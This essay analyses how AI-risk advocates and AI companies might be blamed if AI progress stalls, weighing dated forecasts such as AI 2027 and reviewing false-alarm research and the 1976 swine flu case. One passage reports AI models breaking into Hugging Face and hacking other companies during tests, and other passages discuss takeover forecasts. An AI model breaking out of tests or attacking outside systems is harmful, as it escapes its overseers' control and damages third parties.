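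Ramzanali's main lesson comes from the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform that Congress passed after 2008. Legislators wrote it in a hurry, and America's largest banks are now bigger than they were before the crisis. He wants Congress to debate its response to an AI crash beforehand, and to refuse to bail out AI firms. His main proposals are:

- to ban the circular deals in which suppliers invest in their own customers, if these help cause the crash, and to prosecute fraud;
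- to turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud and pay for AI research that companies drop;
- to expand unemployment insurance, create public jobs and limit the surveillance of workers;
- to separate the ownership of data centres from the development of AI models, much as the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated two kinds of banking;
- to regulate digital utilities, set up a new agency for AI and digital markets, and ban business models based on surveillance.

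None of these targets catastrophic risk, although the new agency could presumably take it on. Ramzanali deliberately limits himself to the consequences of over-investment, but after a crisis legislators also tend to write rules only about what has just gone wrong. Blaming the companies could therefore lead to a lot of regulation but no rules on frontier AI.

A crash could also change very little. For *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?*, Hendrix (2025) interviewed three people who expected a crash to anger the public or worsen the economy, but none was confident of reform. The journalist Brian Merchant thought the anger could exceed that of 2008, because AI executives had publicly boasted that they would replace half of all jobs. Sarah West of the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said that reformers were poorly placed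 to make the needed changes. The economist Ryan Cummings expected the Trump administration to put share prices first and try to revive the hype. A bailout would make people angrier still. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *When it all comes crashing down*, Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, predicts that a bailout would increase political polarisation and perhaps produce "true populist movements".

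In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, Donovan (2025) wants people to question the motives of the techno-optimists now. He argues that if superintelligence does not arrive on time, society will already have spent its money on data centres and a dirtier power grid instead of education, clean energy and climate monitoring. People might well blame the companies by then, but they could not easily undo the companies' gains.

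### Blame for both

Some critics would not distinguish risk advocates from AI companies, because both say that AI is about to become immensely powerful. For example, in *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype* (2026), Roger McNamee, an early investor in Google and Facebook, dismisses the danger from rogue technology and worries instead about errors, the deskilling of young people and, above all, a financial bubble. LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble not the apocalypse* goes further. It predicts a crisis caused by people overestimating AI, and says that the policymakers who should be warning of it are too distracted by Silicon Valley's prophecies. If a crash came, a reader of that essay could blame risk advocates for the bubble itself, arguing that they had drawn attention away from it.

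The two groups have also become harder to tell apart. In September 2026, several Anthropic employees said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Cal Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can create superintelligent AI. After a stall, a critic like Newport could use the employees' statements against the company and against risk advocates in general.

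Risk advocates already face a backlash, even though AI progress is fast. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a wave of attacks that followed a widely shared resignation. The attackers accused people who warn about AI of running a paid campaign to promote left-wing or globalist politics, or to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting these attacks because they want AI to stay unregulated, though he grants that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings. Critics can therefore blame advocates without a stall, whether or not the warnings are accurate. A stall would simplify the accusation, because critics would no longer have to explain who paid whom and could just say that the warnings were wrong and helped to sell a disappointing product.

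Risk advocates may share the blame with AI companies and their investors, but not equally. Someone who loses a job or part of a pension in a crash has a real complaint against the companies and investors, while risk advocates will mostly have caused that person only some worry.

### No blame for anyone

Several people replied to Ó hÉigeartaigh that his worry was overdone. Even if the most dangerous AI was 20 or 30 years away, they argued, AI in 2033 would still be doing impressive things, and people would expect more to come. Few would think the advocates of 2023 had raised a false alarm, because a decade is not long and the technology would obviously matter more than before. One of them argued that even if research stagnated almost completely, companies would still be putting existing AI into schools, offices and people's private lives, with large and often unsettling effects. If that stopped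 too, the cause would probably be something like a severe economic crisis, which would give people other things to think about. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument and thought it was plausible or even likely.

The sceptic replied that visible benefits would discredit the warnings more than failure would. People would find AI useful and apparently harmless, with little direct experience of the harms advocates feared. Some would say that "doomers" had cried wolf and held back something wonderful. The defenders answered that people would keep encountering harms too, such as the case of a chatbot that appeared to have encouraged a suicide. The sceptic doubted that this would help much, because anger about jobs or misinformation does not necessarily lead anyone to make advanced AI safer.

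The sceptic's argument is stronger than the replies. People can be very impressed by AI and still find it ridiculous that anyone expected it to kill them, which is roughly how they view electricity. The replies do make it hard to believe that people would laugh at AI itself, especially now that models are so much more capable than in 2023.

### What each account takes for granted

The accounts differ partly because their authors imagined different events. The table shows what each assumes.

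| Account | Whom people blame | What goes wrong | Harms people see | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ó hÉigeartaigh | Advocates | Dangerous AI is further away than people thought | Everyday harms | Political leaders |
| Piper | Advocates | New models disappoint | Investors' losses, failed start-ups | The public |
| Leicht | Advocates and companies | Markets fall while AI keeps improving | Investors' losses | Policymakers |
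| Ellen | Companies | Funding dries up | Harm to artists, workers and others | Groups already opposed to the companies |
| Ramzanali | Companies | Over-investment causes a crash | Lost jobs and savings | Congress |
| Replies to Ó hÉigeartaigh | Neither | Progress is slow, or research stagnates | Growing disruption from existing AI | The public |

If a stall has a financial cause, the companies are more likely to be blamed, because a crash has obvious victims and culprits. Advocates could also defend themselves by pointing out that models are still improving, if that is true. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* explains that a bubble means only that companies cannot earn back what they invested. In a technical stall, advocates would lose that defence, and the companies might escape much of the anger if share prices fell slowly enough. Piper's account fits this case best.

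None of the accounts covers a stall caused by regulation, which would lead to a different accusation. Companies could say that they had been about to cure diseases when frightened legislators stopped them. Risk advocates would then be blamed for the regulation they had won, and they would have little chance of proving that it had prevented harm.

The harms people see during the stall affect who gains credit as well as who loses it. If people see very few, the warnings look alarmist. Fraud, deepfakes and job losses would turn people against the companies, but critics who had always talked about those harms would benefit more than critics who had warned of extinction. Only something like the uncontrolled systems in "Open Frontier" would clearly help risk advocates.

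Different audiences could also judge the same stall differently. Leicht's argument applies most directly to legislators, because they have written records and may have voted for laws based on a forecast. The wider public has mostly not read the forecasts and would care more about its own losses.

Researchers might be the least surprised by a stall. In a survey quoted in the discussion of Bouchard's *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates much of the recent progress, and fewer might agree now. Still, researchers who never expected scaling to be enough have little reason to feel misled if it isn't, and may keep worrying about whatever comes next.

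Donors' reactions are harder to predict. Yarrow Bouchard warned effective altruists, whose movement funds a lot of work on AI risk, about their confidence that AGI was near. One reply was that even a 10% chance of AGI this decade would justify the spending. A donor who reasoned that way could see a stall without feeling deceived, having already accepted a 90% chance that AGI wouldn't arrive this decade. But another participant pointed out that if much larger models still showed no sign of becoming transformative, AGI in the following decades would also look less likely, and the money might do more good elsewhere. A donor persuaded by this argument could withdraw funding without blaming anybody.

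Different parts of society may therefore react differently to the same stall. If a technical stall leads to a market crash, the most plausible result is probably that the public loudly blames the companies while legislators quietly stop listening to risk advocates. If markets hold up, there may be no public anger, but advocates could still lose their influence in the committees that matter to them. Advocates would fare best if markets crashed while models visibly kept improving, provided that they had not spent the preceding years echoing the companies' marketing.

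## Which warnings a stall would contradict

How much a stall would hurt risk advocates depends partly on what they actually said. Some gave a year and some a probability, while others said only what would follow if AI became far more capable. Critics will tend to lump all of these together, so a scenario writer should start from a list of real warnings and sort it in four steps:

1. Copy the exact words, with the speaker and the date, and keep every "could", "likely" and "unless".
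2. Note the event, the deadline, the probability and anything that has to happen first.
3. Choose dates for the stall, and assume that the best models stay as they were on its first day.
4. Check whether the deadline passes during the stall, and whether any condition was met before it began.

A flat prediction that something will happen by a certain date is false if the date passes without it. A single outcome can't prove a probability false unless it was 0% or 100%, but whoever gave a high one looks worse if the event doesn't happen. A conditional warning stays untested if its condition is never met. The examples below assume a technical stall from January 2027 to the end of 2031.

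### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known warning tied to a specific year is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025. In it, AI automates coding, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In one of two endings, it wipes out humanity. Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario their "best guess" and said their goal was "predictive accuracy", but also that it was one of many possible futures.

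The AI 2027 team did not expect its scenario to happen on schedule. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast, and answered "Sort of no". In lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, 2027 was the most likely year, but his median, the date by which he gave even odds, was 2028, and other authors' medians were later. A year can be the most likely one with only a 20% chance, if every other year has less. In November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario explaining this.

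AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's and his co-author Eli Lifland's median forecasts for when AGI will arrive. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 row applies the shift of about 1.5 years reported in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
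|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that timelines had become slightly shorter again in August 2026. The larger change came on 10 November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without it. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%. The post's full title, "Looks Like the Intelligence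 Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", is less qualified than its contents.

A stall from January 2027 would therefore contradict the November 2026 update much more clearly than the original scenario. If progress had stopped a year earlier, the scenario team's latest medians would have been 2030 and 2035, and a lack of progress through 2027 would not have embarrassed them. One critic, in *My AI predictions for 2027*, looked forward to gloating at Christmas 2027, and an author of the scenario replied that the whole team also expected things to take longer than that. The team can no longer say so, and its exception for a deliberate slowdown would not cover a technical stall. If progress is fast until a stall, forecasters who follow the evidence will have published their shortest timelines just before it.

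After a stall, people would also argue about how wrong the scenario had been, and each side could quote the estimate that suited it. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that by Lifland and Kokotajlo's own estimate, the speed-up from using AI was only 17% of what they had predicted. One reply was that the leading developers' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. By November, Lifland and colleagues had calculated from METR's figures that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

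Other warnings from that month also have short deadlines. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also criticised plans that fail if the crucial events don't happen in 2027. A stall would make him look wrong about the pace, but he could point to that passage.

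### Probabilities over a period

On 9 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues really believed AI could kill all humans, and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low and worried about much more capable ones. His decade runs until September 2036, so the example stall would end with nearly five years of it left.

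Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave no probability, and strictly speaking he was describing other people's beliefs. If the decade ended without such a catastrophe, that wouldn't prove him wrong, though many people would surely think it did.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave a higher probability over a shorter period in November. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes him as giving a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI misalignment would prevent people from going about life normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage such as a major war. If this has not happened by November 2027, that will be the outcome he considered about 80% likely.

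### Conditional warnings and existing abilities

The 2023 extinction statement calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority" (Geudens, 2026, *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'*), but gives neither a date nor a probability. It isn't worded as a conditional, but in practice it warns about what AI more capable than the chatbots of 2023 might do. A stall would leave that warning untested. A long stall would still weaken the case for treating the risk as a priority now, since the threat of pandemics, which the statement ranks alongside AI, would continue.

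Lifland and colleagues warn, in more explicitly conditional terms, that using a misaligned superhuman AI researcher to build better AI would put humanity in an extremely bad position. If the stall starts in January 2027, such an AI probably never exists and the warning stays untested. A later stall would test more of what advocates believe. If a company builds such an AI in September 2027 and progress stops the following January, the forecasters would have got their date right, but the stall would count against their theory, because they expect such an AI to accelerate progress enormously.

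A stall would not contradict warnings about what models can already do. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged hacks by their own systems. The warning that AI agents can break out of tests and attack other companies would still be correct after five years without progress. But five years without serious damage would be fair evidence against predictions that such agents will cause it, because they would have had the ability throughout the stall.

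| Warning | Date | After a stall from January 2027 to the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Wrong from January 2028 |
| Superintelligence during 2027, as a scenario (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | April 2025 | Did not happen; authors' medians were later |
| "Maybe 20%" for severe disruption or death within a year (Shlegeris) | November 2026 | Less credible from November 2027 |
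| AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Coxon) | September 2026 | Not strictly false, but widely seen as false |
| More than 10% for human extinction within a decade (Hubinger) | September 2026 | Slightly less credible; open until September 2036 |
| Extinction risk should be a global priority (2023 statement) | May 2023 | Untested |
| A misaligned AI researcher would be extremely dangerous (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Untested |
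| Existing AI agents can hack other companies | From July 2026 | Still true |

Alexander has said more clearly than most advocates what would prove him wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he wrote that if the world is merely on track for a few cool AI innovations in the 2040s, "then I'm wrong about everything". By that standard, a five-year stall wouldn't be enough to prove him wrong, but a twenty-year stall would.

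### How much trust each warning should cost

Suppose a listener trusts an advocate and a sceptic equally. The advocate gives an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2030, and the sceptic gives 10%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the listener should divide trust in proportion to the probability each gave to that outcome, which was 20% for the advocate and 90% for the sceptic. The advocate's share therefore falls from 50% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. Other pairs of forecasts give very different results.

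| Advocate's probability | Sceptic's probability | Trust left in the advocate if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 10% | 36% |
| 20% | 1% | 45% |
| 10% | 1% | 48% |

The last row is close to Hubinger's case. Someone who gives a 10% chance over a decade should lose almost no credibility if the decade is quiet, and even less after only five quiet years. But the losses add up when a forecaster repeats a modest number every year. If an advocate says 20% every year for five years while the sceptic says 1%, and nothing happens, the advocate's share falls to about 26%.

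Cautious advocates lose little credibility when nothing happens, but their warnings are very hard to check for the same reason. A decade without a catastrophe does little to show whether a 10% or a 1% estimate of the risk was better, so a listener who complains that such a warning can't be tested has a point.

The arithmetic also treats a catastrophe as a single event, whereas an advocate's 80% normally combines two judgements. Say the advocate thought there was a 90% chance of dangerous AI by 2030, and an 89% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, while the sceptic said 20% and 50%. A technical stall shows only that the dangerous AI didn't arrive. The advocate had given that a 10% chance and the sceptic 80%, so trust in the advocate's sense of timing should fall to 11%, which is lower than if catastrophe is treated as a single event. The stall doesn't test their disagreement about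 how dangerous such an AI would be. A listener might reasonably think that someone so wrong about timing is less reliable about danger too, but that is a further inference, so trust in the advocate's judgement of danger should fall by less.

### Why the careful may be punished too

Few people will do these calculations. Many treat a 10% risk as either certain to happen or certain not to, and once it hasn't happened, a 10% warning and an 80% warning sound much the same to them.

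People also hear the warnings together. Hubinger began his post by saying that Coxon was correct, and news reports covered the two men together. According to Geudens, Coxon's warning passed 100 million views. Someone who vaguely remembers the story in 2031 will probably think that people from Anthropic said AI would kill everyone by 2030, and hold it against Hubinger even though the period he gave would have five years left. Newspapers had already reported *AI 2027* as a confident prediction for 2027 while its authors were saying otherwise.

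Some listeners already doubted that careful advocates meant what they said. Wennerberg writes that believing there was a 10–50% chance of human extinction next year would drive him out of his mind, and he finds it very odd that safety researchers respond with charts and qualifiers. He assumes they are sincere but can see why others doubt it. If he is right, the precise language that keeps a stall from contradicting an advocate's warnings also makes the advocate less convincing to the public.

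### A run of harmless steps

Advocates will probably reply to critics with an argument from Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, which describes a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against going higher, but the patient takes 250 mg and 500 mg without harm. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Each warning was reasonable, because some dose had to be fatal and nobody knew which.

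Alexander thinks people make the patient's mistake about AI. When California considered SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of the largest models, some opponents said that safety advocates had already worried about models a hundredth and a tenth of that size, which had turned out harmless. He answers that AI will surely become dangerous at some level of ability, so it's worth checking at each new level, even the tenth time.

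He also shows that a few harmless steps are only weak evidence against a theory that predicts danger. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of disaster under one theory and no chance under another. If the two theories start out equally likely, three safe steps lower the first theory's probability only from 50% to about 48.5%.

A run of harmless steps can still be strong evidence against a warning, most obviously when the person warning gave a high probability each time. If the doctor had said that every dose had a 50% chance of killing the patient, and this theory started out as likely as a theory of no danger, five safe doses would reduce its probability to about 3%. The run is also evidence when the risk has no reason to rise with each step. Alexander's example is "Penny Panic", who says before every election that the Republicans will become dictators if they win. Nothing makes this more likely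 with each election, so listeners should return to their original estimate, and quickly if Penny claimed to be nearly certain.

Even when a run of safe steps is good evidence of safety, the next step may be riskier than the first. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless up to 1,000 mg, and otherwise the fatal dose is equally likely to be anywhere below that. The first 250 mg has a 12.5% chance of killing the patient. After the patient has survived 500 mg, the chance that the drug is harmless has risen to 67%. But the next 250 mg has about a 17% chance of being fatal, because any fatal dose below 1,000 mg must now lie in the upper half of the range. The patient should therefore be more careful than at the start, even though the sceptic is now more likely to be right.

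Alexander's argument fits the years of fast progress better than the stall. In a stall, the patient stays on 500 mg. Five more years at that dose show that 500 mg is fairly safe over the long term but reveal very little about 1,000 mg, and advocates can fairly say so. They can't use the rest of the argument so easily, because Alexander also assumes that the danger rises over time, which doesn't hold in a stall.

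### Have advocates already cried wolf?

Critics often say that people have always expected new technology to end the world, and that AI safety advocates have a record of failed predictions. In early 2025 an essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum, who shares the advocates' worries, checked both claims.

The essayist looked at five past fears about technology. Victorian doctors speculated that the motion of trains drove passengers mad, and by-laws put "insane persons" in separate carriages. New Yorkers feared electric wires after a series of fatal accidents. Some laypeople thought the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but physicists overwhelmingly disagreed. The Y2K computer bug was real, and programmers fixed it. Public fear of nuclear power exceeded the actual risk. The essayist did not find many experts in any of these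 cases who believed the technology would end the world, whereas many experts believe this about AI.

For the second claim, the essayist asked on Twitter for a specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had since proved wrong. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the essayist's followers were mostly sympathetic. No reply supplied such a prediction. The closest said that the protest group Stop AI had once claimed every model trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations risked causing extinction, but the essayist could not verify this. The Future Society, a nonprofit, had proposed strict rules starting at the same threshold in 2023, when companies had already released models above it. The essayist considered the proposal a mistake but not a prediction, since people can want precautions against something unlikely. The essayist concluded that advocates had not cried wolf, but that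 it would be fair to say they had if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appeared within ten years at most.

Critics' best counterexample is Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most influential early writers on AI risk. The website Boys Who Cried AI quotes him in 1999 giving a "greater than 70% chance" that molecular nanotechnology would arrive between 2003 and 2015, and saying that it would kill everyone by default. This forecast was specific and dated, and it was wrong. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes his forecast from a couple of years later that his own team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) used such examples to argue that people should be wary of deferring to him, though Garfinkel later said he should have either dropped his overall claim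 about deference or defended it more explicitly. Yudkowsky was in his late teens in 1999, has disowned everything he wrote up to 2001, and called the AI date only a guess. The examples are fair evidence about his early judgement but weak evidence about everyone who worries about AI now.

Nanotechnology weakens the essayist's historical argument more, because it was not among the five cases. Around 2000, some serious thinkers worried about "grey goo", tiny self-copying machines that would consume everything. Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil argued that friendly AI could be a defence against it. The technology did not arrive. This is probably the closest precedent for a stall after an extinction warning, and some of the same people now warn about AI.

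Other lists of failed AI predictions are less relevant than they look because they mostly contain promises about what AI would do, not warnings of disaster. Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big "AI Takeover" Come at a Cost* (2021) includes a 1970 claim that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, and Kurzweil's forecast for 2029, which isn't due yet. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* adds Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 call to stop training radiologists, which does matter to anyone who relies on his sense of timing. The essayist defends Hinton by pointing out that his 2023 forecast of smarter-than-human AI within five to 20 years can't fail before 2043, but Hinton had already been wrong once about how fast AI would replace people.

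Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) objects more broadly that so many people have expected technology to destroy civilisation, and their ideas have spread in such similar ways, that a common social pattern is probably at work. That is a good reason to discount a warning's popularity, but it is little evidence of whether the warning is true. Palladium accepts that each warning needs to be judged on its own reasoning.

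The essayist's narrow conclusion mostly holds, since by early 2025 critics could name hardly any dated prediction of AI catastrophe that had failed. But this was partly because hardly any had come due. Advocates have since predicted a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, a possible takeover within a year, and a one-in-five chance of disaster by November 2027. If the stall began in January 2027, anyone who repeated the Twitter request a year later would get many replies.

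## What research and past cases show about false alarms

A listener who weighed the evidence correctly would lose very little trust in a careful forecaster after one false alarm. Researchers have spent four decades studying how people actually respond, mostly after warnings of tornadoes, hurricanes and floods. They still disagree about how much false alarms make people ignore later warnings outside the laboratory (the "cry-wolf effect"), and field estimates range from no effect to a moderate drop in response. Past cases of large warnings that seemed not to come true are harder to interpret, because by then people were also angry about money, side effects and motives.

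### Laboratory experiments

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz began the modern study of false alarms with his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they would receive an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again. After this single false alarm, they were less afraid of the second threat, judging by physical signs such as heart rate. But Breznitz was mainly measuring fear, and people can become less afraid of a danger and still protect themselves from it.

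In LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, students ran an imaginary road maintenance company and decided on each of 60 winter nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting made sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. The most cautious version of a computer adviser recommended salting on 56 nights and was wrong on 68% of them, while the least cautious version recommended it on 15 nights and was wrong on 53% of them. LeClerc (2014), *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes the experiment in more detail.

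Among the 354 students in the analysis, average trust rose from 2.33 to 2.76 on a six-point scale, a little under half a standard deviation, as the false-alarm rate fell from 68% to 53%. But students followed the advice most in the two middle versions, and the least cautious version had no influence on them, perhaps because it missed too many frosts. Cutting false alarms from 64% to 60% made no detectable difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

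Adding the probability of frost to the advice worked better. Students complied more and made better decisions, and their trust probably rose too. This is encouraging for risk advocates who give probabilities. But in an earlier experiment with much the same task, LeClerc found that when the chance of frost was roughly 17–23%, students who saw the number salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast, although salting was the better choice. Many AI warnings give a probability in that range or below it. Giving a probability may therefore protect an advocate's credibility but make the audience less likely to act.

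In another part of the earlier experiment, some students got a run of poor forecasts followed by better ones, and their trust did not recover. The game took only one session, so it is weak evidence of how people would feel after five years.

### Hurricanes, tornadoes and floods

In 1996, officials ordered people to leave parts of the South Carolina coast for Hurricane Bertha and then again for Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) examined how people responded to the repeated orders and found no cry-wolf effect. Residents relied largely on their own judgement of the risk and felt that official orders did not take their personal situations into account.

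Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, provide the strongest evidence that false alarms do harm. They analysed more than 20,000 US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm rates. An increase of one standard deviation in the rate was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. The effect is large, but Simmons and Sutter could not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways they did not account for.

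Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed 804 households by telephone within weeks of 17 tornado events or warnings and asked what people had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. The published coefficients imply that ten extra percentage points of false alarms reduced the odds of taking any action by about 18%. If 60% of households would otherwise have acted, about 55% would do so. The same increase reduced the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%. Only 11% of the sampled numbers produced an interview, and Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

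Unlike Trainor and colleagues, *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that the real false-alarm rate in people's counties did not predict whether they reported acting on a warning. It used four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the south-eastern US. Weak data alone do not explain the result. A calculation from the reported p-values suggests that a false-alarm rate ten percentage points higher could plausibly have cut the odds of acting by about 6% at most, a third of Trainor and colleagues' estimate.

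Recent studies in Japan are just as divided. Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, compared 127 municipalities in the 2018 floods and found more deaths, injuries and property losses where false alarms were more common. The evidence for this is thin, because they had false-alarm rates only for four prefectures, not for each municipality, and had to assume that the rates during the floods were the same as before. Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi (2025), in *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, surveyed 419 residents of Chiba after a tropical storm and found that those who thought false alarms were common were not significantly less likely to protect themselves. Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, surveyed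 997 people in Kyushu and found that those who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate.

### Why the studies disagree

The false-alarm rate people perceive is almost unrelated to the real rate. In surveys by Lim and colleagues, people guessed that 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms, when the average for their counties was about 87%. Nearly two-thirds of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at one or two on a ten-point scale, although most of the areas had real rates above 50%.

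| Study | Effect of more actual false alarms | Effect of more perceived false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter, US tornadoes | More deaths and injuries | Not measured |
| Trainor and colleagues, US tornadoes | Less protective action | None found |
| Lim and colleagues, US tornadoes | None found | Slightly more protective action |
| Kotani and colleagues, Japanese floods | More deaths, injuries and property losses | Not measured |
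| Matsuda and colleagues, Japanese storm | Not measured | None found |
| Watanabe and colleagues, Japanese floods | No effect on perceptions | Less evacuation |

Cause and effect may be reversed in the odd result from Lim and colleagues, since people who shelter every time will notice more of the occasions when nothing happens. For AI, the right-hand column matters more because nobody keeps an official count of failed warnings. People will judge by whatever list of failed predictions they see, and critics are already compiling such lists.

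Studies also differ in whether they measure intentions or behaviour. When Lim and colleagues asked how people would respond after a false alarm, 44% said they would be more critical of future warnings, but 58% said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions, so some people said both. According to Kotani and colleagues, one Japanese survey found that even a single false tsunami alarm could reduce people's intention to evacuate next time. Such answers are weak evidence of how people will act when the next warning comes, and a poll taken during an AI stall would have the same problem.

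The third difficulty is deciding what a false alarm is. If a tornado flattens the next town, the forecaster was nearly right, but a resident may remember only that nothing happened at home. About 41% of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed described a false alarm as a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen as predicted. Another 35% described it as a warning given without good cause, and some of them said that the forecasters had lied. Experiments by Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and others suggest that people who take a near miss as proof that they were safe prepare less, while people who see how close they came to disaster prepare more. People could interpret AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in either way.

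Lim and colleagues found that when a predicted tornado didn't arrive, most people mainly felt relief and gratitude rather than anger. In Kyushu, people who felt positively about perceived false alarms were less discouraged by them from evacuating, and Watanabe and colleagues suggest that officials call a false alarm a "practice swing" instead of a "swing and a miss". This may be optimistic when responding to a false alarm is expensive.

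### How large an effect to assume

None of these studies gives a figure for AI. As a starting point, a scenario writer could assume that a stall reduces the share of people who would act on a new warning by between zero and a fifth. The upper end is a judgement, and is more than twice the drop in the example based on Trainor and colleagues' figures. In that example, a ten-point rise in the false alarm rate cut the share of households acting from 60% to about 55%, or by roughly a twelfth.

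Whether a one-fifth drop in support changes the outcome depends on how much support there was to begin with. If 60 of 100 legislators would have voted for emergency rules before the stall, a one-fifth drop leaves 48, and the rules fail. If 80 would have voted for them, 64 remain, and the rules still pass. A writer should therefore decide on the initial level of support before worrying about the exact size of the drop.

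Trust falls much further when the same system repeatedly gives the same people false alarms. In Carnation, Washington, sirens falsely warned eight times in four years that a dam had failed. One resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she knew that waiting was probably wrong. A scenario in which trust collapses this far needs either many failed warnings or some other grievance. The next three cases all involved other grievances.

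### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that resembled the one thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested the virus had infected about 200 others at the base. David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole country before winter. President Gerald Ford announced the programme in March, and Congress provided $135 million.

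Officials stated the warning with more certainty as it moved up through the government. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the health department in 1978, found that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody had asked them for a number. Meanwhile, the health secretary had told the White House budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year.

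No pandemic came. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when the government suspended vaccination because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. Later studies estimated about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The government had accepted liability for injuries, so it paid claims for years.

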